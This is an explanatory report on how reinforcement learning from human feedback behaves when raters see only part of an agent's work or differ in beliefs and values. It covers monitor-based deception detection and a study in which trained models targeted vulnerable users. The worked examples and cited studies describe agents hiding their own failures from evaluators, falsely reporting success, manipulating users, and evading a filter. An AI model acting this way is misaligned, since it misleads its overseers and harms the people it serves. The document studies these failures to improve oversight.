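Emmons and colleagues ask whether an AI assistant that shares the human's reward would ever restrict what the human sees. They use an assistance game, in which only the human knows the shared reward and both may have a partial view of the world. The human acts in the game instead of labeling runs, so the results only partly carry over to RLHF.

In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging disabled, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which yields 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the human does best by not running it, which yields 0. If the assistant first turns logging back on, the human runs the experiment only when CUDA is installed, which yields 0.5 on average (calculated here). The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, because it benefits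 when the human decides well, not when it gets a good score.

Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative view. One view is strictly more informative than another if a fixed procedure, such as deleting lines from a full log, can turn the first into the second without knowing the true state, and no such procedure can do the reverse.

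By this definition, adding `2>/dev/null` in the installation task is not interference (worked out for this report). A successful installation still prints a line, so anyone who knows that the agent tried to install can infer failure when no line appears. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference leaves a human who knows the assistant's policy less certain but still calibrated.

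They find three reasons why a well-meaning assistant might interfere.

- **To pass on what it knows.** A human looks at a list of ten CUDA versions, some of them available. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software, and it removes the incompatible ones from the list. If the human knows that the assistant does this, the shorter list is actually more informative. Free and reliable communication would remove the need to interfere, but reading messages takes time and people can misunderstand them.
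- **To learn what the human wants.** A human picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine on the human's behalf. When both computers on offer are CPU machines, the assistant makes one look like a GPU machine to see which the human prefers. If all preferences are equally likely, this costs 0.5 on the first choice and gains 5 on the second (calculated here). The display is false, and the incentive disappears if the human can simply state a preference.
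- **To prevent mistakes.** If the human chooses by the Boltzmann formula, less information can lead to better choices.

Emmons and colleagues measured the first of these incentives in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and in one version the assistant sees the second number for two of them. The assistant can hide some products, and the human chooses among the rest. The table gives the chosen product's average value for the two extremes of human choice, calculated here from the rules of the game.

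| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks the highest visible number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the human chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products and in effect choose for them. A perfectly consistent human still gains slightly when the assistant hides the least promising product, but loses when it hides three or more. In the simulations, hiding products could only do harm if the assistant had no private information. A filtered log is therefore not proof to an auditor that an agent has bad intent, since the agent may have filtered it to pass on something it knows.

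### Does the Boltzmann incentive describe people?

In Emmons and colleagues' example of the third incentive, a human must choose between two flags for a terminal command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that identifies the better flag but not how much better it is. With the summary, the better flag has an expected value of 4. At β = 1, the human's average results are

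full page: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93.

The figures are correct, and the summary does better than the full page by about 0.07. With the full page, the human picks the wrong flag 27% of the time when the better one is worth 1, and almost never when it is worth 7. With the summary, the error rate is always 1.8%.

The human's errors with the full manual page come from the assumption that people often choose the worse option when little is at stake, even if they have just read which one is better. Emmons and colleagues explain that the page is more complicated and therefore easier to misread, but its length does not enter the calculation, so a one-line page would give the same result. If the human instead picked the wrong flag 10% of the time regardless of the stakes, both pages would give 3.6 and the incentive would vanish (calculated here).

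The effect of β also doesn't fit the explanation. Under the formula, careless readers (those with low β) do better with the full page, whereas they should benefit most from a summary if difficult reading were the problem. At β = 0.5 the full page gives 3.71 and the summary 3.52, and the summary does better only when β is above about 0.77 (calculated here). Emmons and colleagues prove that a sufficiently noisy human never does better without the extra information, and call this counterintuitive. For a sufficiently consistent human, they prove the opposite when the information concerns only how much better the best option is. The printed statement of this second result has its inequality reversed, but the proof supports the result as given here.

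People make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, as participants did when they compared tilted bars in the experiment that Xing used. But those participants had to work out which bar was better, whereas both pages in this example tell the human which flag to choose. The calculated incentive therefore reflects the noise formula more than it reflects people. Assistants may still have good reason to shorten long documents, because people misread them. To establish that, researchers would have to measure how often people choose wrongly after reading each version, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

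### Evaluators who can look further

An evaluator with a partial view can also get help from a second model. Li and colleagues train this model, the monitor, to read the agent's full record and point out deception, while a fixed verifier checks each claim and penalizes the agent when it accepts the claim. In the installation task, the monitor would see `2>/dev/null` in the command itself. A perfect verifier gives the monitor +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there is none, and −c for anything else. Li and colleagues prove that honest behavior and accurate monitoring remain the only equilibrium with an imperfect verifier, provided that its average score for any claim is off by less than c/2 and that the penalties outweigh what the agent gains from misleading the evaluator. Since wrongly rejecting a true accusation changes the score by 2c, the first condition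 requires the verifier to reject any given true accusation less than 25% of the time. The three verifiers they tested rejected 9–24% on average, but the theorem needs the limit to hold in every case. The method worked well on three small models. Use of the forbidden tool in the question-answering task fell from almost 100% to zero, and deceptive replies in the role-playing task fell to 6–9%, compared with 18–60% for the best alternative method on each model. With a monitor that did not keep learning, deception fell at first and then rose again as the agent found wording that the monitor missed.

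## Many raters with different beliefs and values

The standard model has one evaluator, but preference datasets pool the labels of hundreds or thousands of people. Two people who read the same pair of logs may disagree because they want different things, because they hold different beliefs about what the logs leave out, or because one of them chooses less reliably. In the installation task, each rater then has a personal penalty r for hidden failures, a personal suspicion p_H and a personal inverse temperature β. When such a rater compares a silent log with a visible failure, the log-odds of choosing the silent log are

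β × (5 − p_H(5 + r)).

Quite different raters can give the same labels, and then we can't tell them apart however many labels we collect on this pair. The silent log looks better by 1 both to a rater with r = 5 and p_H = 0.4 and to one who minds hidden failures three times as much (r = 15) but suspects them half as often (p_H = 0.2). A third rater who sees a gap of only 0.5 but has twice the β would choose the silent log just as often.

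How developers should handle a disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If raters disagree about what happened, evidence can settle the dispute. For example, if an audit shows that every silent log hides a failure, the rater with r = 5 now prefers the visible failure by 5 and the rater with r = 15 prefers it by 15, so they agree on which log is better. If raters disagree about how bad a hidden failure is, evidence can't settle it, and someone has to decide how much each person's values count. If the disagreement comes from careless choices, developers should collect more labels or give the careless raters less weight.

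### Two groups of raters

Suppose that all raters have r = 5 and the same β, but 60% are trusting (p_H = 0.4) and 40% are suspicious (p_H = 0.95). Their average suspicion is 0.62, above the single-evaluator threshold of 0.5, so a single evaluator with this suspicion would teach the agent to log its failures. The table shows this report's calculation of how often labels from the two groups would favor the silent log over a visible failure.

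| β | Trusting raters | Suspicious raters | All labels pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 39% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 1% | 44% |
| 1.6 | 83% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | under 0.1% | 57% |

Once β is 1 or more, raters almost always prefer a visible success to either log, so which log the learner ranks higher depends on the direct comparison between the two. The agent learns to log honestly at β = 1 but to hide its failures at β = 3, even though the raters' beliefs and values are the same. With a success rate of p = 0.5, hiding failures lowers the true value by 2.5.

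More reliable raters make the outcome worse because a label records which log a person prefers but not by how much. The silent log looks better by 1 to the trusting raters and worse by 4.5 to the suspicious ones, for an average difference of −1.2. When choices are noisy, the labels still carry some information about the size of these differences, because people make fewer mistakes when the gap is large. As β rises, the raters within each group choose almost unanimously, so the larger group's preference wins. With a single evaluator, changing β only rescales the scores.

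Even without this effect, one can't replace the raters with an average rater if the more suspicious raters also penalize more heavily. Suppose half the raters have p_H = 0.8 and r = 9, and the other half have p_H = 0.2 and r = 1. A rater with the average values, 0.5 and 5, would be indifferent between the two logs. But the average gap across both groups is −1.2, which disfavors the silent log (calculated here).

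### Pooled training ranks options by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the general rule behind this example. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that a Bradley-Terry learner ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. Here an option's Borda count is its chance of being preferred to another option, averaged over the other options and all raters.

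As in the three-item attention example, the proof relies on the fitted scores predicting each option's actual number of wins. The model predicts that an option with a higher score will do better against every opponent, and so win more often overall. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the actual win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of options, and a learner that can give each option any score.

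Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. Mentioning the grant helps the poorer users a great deal and only slightly annoys the others, so it has the higher average utility. But not mentioning it wins more comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

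The Borda order does match the order of average utilities when disagreement affects all options alike, meaning that each option's deviations from its average utility are independent of the other options' and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. The two-group example breaks this condition because the raters agree about the visible failure and disagree only about the silent log. Such uneven disagreement is likely to be common when something is hidden, since people can differ much more about what they can't see.

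As with uneven attention, the ranking also depends on what else the raters compare. Suppose β = 3 and the dataset also contains a run that visibly fails and breaks another program, which every rater values at −6. In 100 comparisons of each pair, the silent log is preferred about 117 times (57 over the visible failure and 60 over the run that breaks another program), and the visible failure is preferred about 143 times (43 and 100). The learner now ranks the visible failure higher, and the agent logs honestly, even though 57% of labels still favor the silent log in direct comparisons between the two (calculated for this report).

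Under Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the original example with three logs at β = 3, the silent log has 57 wins and the visible failure 43. If the suspicious raters falsely claim to prefer a visible failure to a visible success, the visible failure gains 40 wins and overtakes the silent log, while success remains first. The agent then logs its failures, as the suspicious raters wanted. But the trusting raters can respond by claiming that a silent log beats a success. The silent log then has 117 wins, success 100 and the visible failure 83, so the agent learns to stop after the drivers and never try CUDA (worked here). Both groups would have preferred an honest attempt. Paid raters have little reason to vote like this, since they rarely use the resulting model, but users who rate their own assistant might.

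### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how poorly such training can serve users on average. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with the same β for everyone. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all possible populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the trained policy can give users as little as half the best achievable average utility.

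If each user makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The proof uses a population like the one in the Pell Grant example. A small minority gives one option a utility of 1, and everyone else slightly prefers every other option. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every option wins exactly half of its comparisons, so a learner cannot identify the valuable one.

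When nothing holds the policy near its starting point, RLHF's distortion is greater than D but no greater than D². If users choose their least valued option over their most valued one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6, which puts RLHF's distortion between 2.3 and 5.5. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a policy no rival beats on average, has a distortion of exactly D.

Developers usually penalize the policy for moving too far from the starting model, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In one example, nearly all comparisons involve an option c that the starting model almost never produces, so the learner scores the other options, a and b, by how they do against c. Most raters mildly prefer a to b, but a tiny minority loves b. Because of that minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does and gets the higher score. The penalty keeps the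 model from producing c, so training picks b over a. The example requires the compared outputs to differ from those the model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion gets when the two match. If the options in a pair are not drawn independently of each other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

Typical losses may be far smaller than these worst cases. In the two-group example with β = 3 and p = 0.5, the raters on average value hiding at 2.9 and honest logging at 3.5. After all values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the average for honest logging is only 1.05 times the average for hiding (calculated here).

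That ratio also shows that average utility takes each rater's estimate at face value, so a false belief counts as much as a real preference. The raters think hiding makes them worse off by 0.6, but the true loss is 2.5. Average utility is a defensible target when people want different things, but when they disagree about what happened, one of them may be right, and the target should be the truth. In this case, the suspicious 40% are nearly right once the agent hides every failure.

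Methods that skip the separate reward model have the same problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that direct preference optimization (DPO) also orders answers by Borda count, weighted by how often each answer appears in the data. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but DPO favors medium ones.

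They also tested how much the choice of alternatives matters, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each possible answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. These estimates come from survey responses rather than tests of trained language models, but they suggest that the problem doesn't require contrived preferences.

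### What it helps to know about each rater

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average from the same labels if raters always choose what they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any choice formula that varies smoothly with value, including Boltzmann's. In the two-group example at β = 3, the silent log wins 57% of its comparisons with a visible failure. The percentage would be the same if every rater considered the silent log better by 0.1, but the actual average is −1.2 (calculated here).

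Knowing which labels came from the same person helps reveal disagreement between raters. If everyone had the same preferences, two independent labels from one person would both favor the silent log 33% of the time. With the two groups, they both favor it 54% of the time (calculated here). Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate the size of the disagreement, and add a correction to DPO that brings it closer to the average reward.

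If one rater of every type labels every pair, and the types are equally common, the learner can find the policy that is best for the average reward by keeping only the pairs on which all the raters agree. This works because the odds that they all prefer one option rather than the other depend on the sum of the differences in value that each rater sees between the two. In a test with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

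Using only unanimous verdicts discards most of the data. Suppose a panel of three trusting and two suspicious raters compares a silent log with a visible failure. Their gaps add up to −6, so unanimous verdicts correctly favor the visible failure, and overwhelmingly so. But the panel is unanimous only 1.9% of the time at β = 1, and about once in 9,000 comparisons at β = 3 (calculated here). Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that finds the best policy must discard every disagreement. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. This uses all the data, but it still requires learning how strongly each type prefers one log to the other. At β = 3 the suspicious raters almost never choose the silent log, so their labels give little evidence of whether they consider it worse by 4 or by 40.

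Siththaranjan and colleagues propose treating disagreement among raters as a warning. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. They trained it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the data didn't show which raters had judged which. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored a harmful answer above a safe refusal for 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

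In the installation task, opinions of the silent log range from −3 to −8.5, so a cautious score of this kind would penalize it, and the agent would log its failures. The rule works there because the more negative group is closer to the truth. On a question of taste, the same rule would give a veto to whoever objects most strongly.

### When the AI system can tell who is judging

So far, the agent has faced the whole population at once, but an assistant trained on ratings from its own users often knows something about the person giving the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of such training in four kinds of simulated conversation where some users would reward harmful behavior.

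| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

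The booking conversations closely resemble the installation task, except that the assistant reports on its own work.

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. When all users rewarded harmful behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

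They then changed the therapy conversations so that most users rewarded sound advice. Each user came with a short profile, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model also learned to target vulnerable users when their profiles didn't include the word "gullible". In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users faster than before. In another version, both kinds of user opened the conversation identically, so the model could distinguish them only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

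An agent that recognizes its raters faces a separate threshold for each of them, so a threshold for a single evaluator can't predict how it will behave. Suppose 2% of users have p_H = 0.4 and the rest have p_H = 0.95. Their average suspicion is 0.94, far above 0.5, and the pooled labels would strongly favor honest logging. An agent that can tell the users apart gets its best ratings by hiding failures from the 2% and showing them to everyone else. At p = 0.5, each affected user loses 2.5, but the average loss over all users is only 0.05 (calculated here), so an audit of average quality would probably miss it. The size of the vulnerable group affects how many examples training has to learn from, but not whether targeting that group improves the agent's ratings.

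When the agent is unsure about the user, there is again a threshold, now in its confidence that the user is trusting. With the earlier two groups, and ratings that reflect how good each log looks, hiding raises the agent's expected rating if that confidence is above 82%, since at that point the expected gain of 0.82 × 1 roughly balances the expected loss of 0.18 × 4.5 (calculated here). The agent's confidence depends on how common each kind of user is and on what the user says. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the error rates in their version with identical openings to change with the share of vulnerable users.

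They tried two main remedies. Mixing standard safety data into training reduced the harm only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. But in the booking conversations, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect. The filter's input included the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hidden errors as an example of deception.

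Standard tests also did not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety data improved models' scores on these benchmarks, but the models were still harmful in the therapy conversations.

Language models with written instructions played the users in these experiments, and no real people took part. Some situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does. The results are good evidence that training can find and exploit a small group of users who are recognizable and reward harmful replies. The experiments didn't measure how many real users would reward such replies, or how easily a model could recognize them.

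Paid raters offer some protection here because the model usually has no information about them. It can learn only what works on raters as a group, unless the raters hold the conversations themselves and reveal something about who they are.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

If some raters are careless, developers can try to estimate each person's β along with the scores. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* without using questions whose answers are known in advance. Their model gives each worker a β between −1 and 1, where 0 means random answers and a negative value means the worker tends to choose the worse option. The algorithm alternates between estimating each worker's β from how well their choices match the current scores and recalculating the scores, giving more influence to workers with a larger β.

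On about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces looked older, a model that estimates workers' reliability ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly by actual age, compared with 79.0% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of texts, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The gains are small, perhaps partly because the faces dataset's collectors had already removed workers who failed easy questions. The advantage grew much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers. Estimating reliability therefore protects against bad workers but adds little when most workers are already trying.

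Age is also an ideal case, since every pair has a right answer. The method assumes one true score per item, so it has to treat a rater with different values or beliefs as unreliable. In the two-group example at β = 3, with all three pairs of logs compared equally often, the best fit of this kind ranks the silent log above the visible failure. It also gives the suspicious raters the lower reliability because they are outnumbered, even though they are closer to the truth (both results calculated here).

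Reliability can also depend on a person's background. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate reliability, β, as a function of rater characteristics such as age, along with a single reward function shared by all raters. Labels depend only on the product of reliability and value gap, so the researchers have to fix part of the reliability function in advance to separate the two. Their method also gives a margin of error for each reward, so a developer can choose the answer with the highest lower estimate instead of the highest average estimate.

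The assumption that all raters share one reward is again the weak point. System administrators know that `2>/dev/null` discards error messages, so they will be more suspicious of silent logs than most people. If administrators are a minority among the raters, a model that allows people to differ only in reliability may assign them low reliability on installation logs.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale. One rater may give nearly everything 80 out of 100, while another uses the whole range. For each rater, the method estimates an offset and a slope that convert the reward model's score into that person's ratings. It pulls both estimates toward the average for all raters, more strongly for people who have given few ratings. Among 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations rated by people in many countries, this reduced the typical prediction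 error by 8.6%.

But as long as every slope is positive, the correction can't change which of two answers scores higher for a given person. Raj proves this, and in the experiment the share of correctly ordered pairs stayed at 68.3%. If the shared reward model scores the silent log above a visible failure, the corrected scores will too, for both suspicious and trusting raters.

### Biases that all raters share

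All these methods learn from differences between raters, so they can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe one way such a mistake could arise. They suggest that raters under stress, for instance from reading distressing material all day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. Raters who work for the same contractor under the same conditions would shift in the same direction. The paper proposes this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but reports no data of its own. Most of the evidence it cites on working conditions comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

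The paper's arithmetic is still useful because it separates two effects that are easy to confuse. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain answer by δ, then the pooled chance rises by f × δ. More raters don't reduce this amount. Correlation between raters has a different effect, which is to make the dataset less informative than its size suggests. If raters work in clusters of n people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, then N raters are worth only

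N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters count as about 48. Hiring more clusters fixes that problem, but leaves the shift of f × δ where it was.

Training can amplify a small shift in raters' preferences. Suppose that 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and that stress makes these raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting answer. The pooled preference for that answer then rises from 50% to 53%, and the learned reward favors it by 0.12. The effect on the trained model depends on how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of the comforting answer rise by a factor of 3.3 (calculated here from the paper's formula). These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the share of labels from stressed raters (f) or the size of their shift (δ) for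 actual RLHF raters.

A partial view biases raters in the same way even without stress, because they all see the same log and miss the same facts. Raters who trust silent logs will mostly agree with one another, so any method based on agreement will rate them as reliable. A lone administrator who rejects those logs will look careless or even hostile. Golden questions would correct this only if some came from audited runs in which developers know that a silent log hid a failure.

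## Written instructions and rubrics

Developers usually give raters written guidelines, so raters seldom judge by their own values alone. Some developers also publish a constitution or a specification of the desired behavior, and Lang and colleagues cite such documents to defend their assumption of a single evaluator. But their model also fixes what the evaluator sees of the run and believes about anything the log leaves out. Written instructions can change both of these, as well as the values raters apply.

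### Three instructions for the installation task

Suppose that raters have p_H = 0.3 and r = 5, so that training on their labels teaches the agent to hide its errors. Developers could tell the raters to penalize hidden failures more heavily, which raises r; to treat silence as failure, which sets p_H to 1; or to read the agent's commands, which changes the observation function because `2>/dev/null` is visible there. The table, calculated for this report, gives the policy that training would select under each instruction, with its true value (always at r = 5) in brackets.

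| Instruction | Score of a silent log | Selected policy at p = 0.5 | Selected policy at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | Hide errors (1) | Hide errors (−5) |
| Use a penalty of r = 20 | −6.5 | Log normally (3.5) | Log normally (−1) |
| Treat silence as failure | −9 | Log normally (3.5) | Log normally (−1) |
| Read the commands | 1 after stopping, −9 after a hidden failure | Log normally (3.5) | Stop after the drivers (1) |

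When CUDA installs half the time, any of the three instructions is enough. When it installs one time in five, the agent should stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1. Under "treat silence as failure", however, stopping scores −9, hiding failures scores −5 and attempting CUDA with normal logging scores −1, so training picks the logged attempt. The rule has replaced deceptive inflation with overjustification. Compared with stopping, the logged attempt reduces underestimation from 10 to 0 but lowers the true value from 1 to −1. This is still much better than the true value of −5 without the rule, when the agent would hide its failures.

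Of the three instructions, only telling raters to read the commands gives the right policy in both columns, because it lets them tell an honest stop from a hidden failure. The other two instructions lower the scores of both honest stops and hidden failures. Reading the commands takes raters more time, and the instruction fails if they skip the commands or the agent can conceal them.

A rubric can treat silence as failure unless the agent states that it never tried to install CUDA, but raters then need to check that statement against a record the agent didn't write. The rule protects an agent that stops honestly, but an agent that has hidden a failure can make the same statement. If raters believe the statement, hiding again outscores stopping by 3 to 1 at p = 0.2. If they doubt it, the earlier threshold of 5/(5 + r) returns, now applied to their suspicion of the statement instead of the silence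 (calculated for this report).

Question answering has the same problem with answers such as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. The other nine give such answers the same score as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tried giving full marks for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer.

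In the installation task, an attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of success, p, is above 1/3, so stopping should score somewhere between failure and success. The agent would attempt any installation with a chance of success if stopping scored the same as failure, and would have no reason to attempt one if stopping scored the same as success. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

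Under the rule in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a model could earn full marks by expressing uncertainty every time. The trained model expressed uncertainty on 55.2% of questions in one dataset and 27.5% in another. The paper attributes this to the fact that keeping confident answers and giving up doubtful ones raises the reward with the least change in behavior. So training moved the model in the direction the rule rewarded, but not all the way to the policy the theory would predict.

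### Do shared instructions produce a single evaluator?

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI graders, which are easier to test in bulk than people. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's model specification. One model flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36%. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42. The researchers examined cases of disagreement and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text rather than oversights. In one case, the models disagreed about whether deliberately giving only part of the information breaks a rule about being factual. Raters would have to decide the same question when judging a log whose error messages had been switched off.

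*SpecEval* (2025) reports a more favorable result. Its AI judges differed in strictness, but nearly all their average scores were within 0.05 of the mean across judges, whether the judges applied guidelines from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The two results are compatible, because judges can give similar average scores while disagreeing about individual responses. The individual verdicts matter for training because they determine which behavior earns a reward.

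More detailed instructions can increase agreement without making the verdicts reliable. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked a panel of language models which requirements an automated verifier could check. A more specific rubric cut the share of contested cases by 30.9 percentage points on the EU's AI Act and by 19.6 points on American financial rules, but it did not help with rules for AI agents. On the cases the rubric settled, the panel was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for its majority vote without the rubric. When the researchers replaced the rubric's eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones, the panel was right on 75.9% of the cases that version settled.

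A specification can therefore bring graders closer to a single evaluator, but that evaluator may be wrong.

### Teaching people the assumed choice model

Developers might train people to fit the formula rather than change it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle drives across a grid, gaining and losing points on the way to a goal. They taught participants the scoring rules, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

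They studied two main ways of judging a path. One is by its return, the points it collects, as in the standard model. The other is by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. For example, a gamble that was the best choice but failed has a low return and no regret.

| What the researchers changed | Participants per group | Shift toward judging by return | Shift toward judging by regret |
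|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's return or regret | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

For the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people toward judging by return, while asking which reflected better decision-making moved them only slightly toward judging by regret. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed to encourage a third way of judging instead significantly increased conformity to regret.

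People who had learned to calculate returns followed the return-based model of preferences more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what can be inferred from comparisons of returns.

Whether a rater judges by return or by regret could matter a great deal for hidden failures. At p = 0.5 and r = 5, stopping and hiding each have an average value of 1, which is 2.5 less than an honest attempt. A rater who judges by regret therefore marks a silent log down by 2.5 whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. This rater doesn't mark down a visible failure at all, because attempting the installation openly was the right decision. By this report's own calculation, honest logging scores better than hiding at every level of suspicion, so the third prediction, that hiding starts at p_H = 5/(5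 + r), fails for this rater.

People may already lean toward the regret model, since in the test with a new game the untrained group followed it more closely than the trained group followed the return model. But everyone in these experiments saw the complete path and knew the scoring rules, whereas a rater can't judge a decision to install CUDA without some idea of the odds. The groups were also small, and the significance tests compared individual labels, many of them from the same person, so they probably overstate how well the results would generalize. The experiments show that training can change how people turn values into choices, but they don't test whether it can correct a belief about something people weren't shown.

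### Whose judgment is the true return?

All the error calculations compare a score with the true return G, and instructions raise the question of whose values G represents. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts of what raters are for. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide independent evidence about facts or the community's preferences, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The table applies these accounts to the installation task, and its last two columns are this report's own analysis.

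| What raters provide | The true return of a run | Status of "treat silence as failure" |
|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgment | The value the designers would give it after seeing everything | Legitimate, if the designers want it |
| Evidence about facts | Its value given what really happened, such as whether CUDA works | Makes raters report failures they may not believe in |
| Evidence about preferences | The value the community would give it after seeing everything | Hides how much people actually mind |
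| Authority | The value a representative panel would settle on after seeing everything | Legitimate if the panel adopts it, not if designers impose it |

The words "after seeing everything" are essential because, without them, raters would only have to predict what the designers would say about the same log. A rater who approved a hidden failure would then be correct whenever the designers would have been fooled too, and the overestimation error would be zero by definition. A panel has the authority to decide how much hidden failures matter, which sets r, but not to settle factual questions such as whether CUDA is installed.

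Coyne argues that the accounts call for different procedures. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the designers can check raters' answers against their own and overrule raters freely. OpenAI said it aimed to align InstructGPT to its researchers' preferences, and it counted it against rater applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The same screening would defeat the purpose if raters were supposed to represent the public. Vague instructions cause trouble under every account. Raters told to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views, so their labels may mix different versions of G.

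This also limits the defense based on a constitution. According to Coyne, when developers write the principles and a language model applies them, the choice of principles extends the developers' judgment. But the application draws on whatever the model absorbed from its training text, so the document fixes only some of the values.

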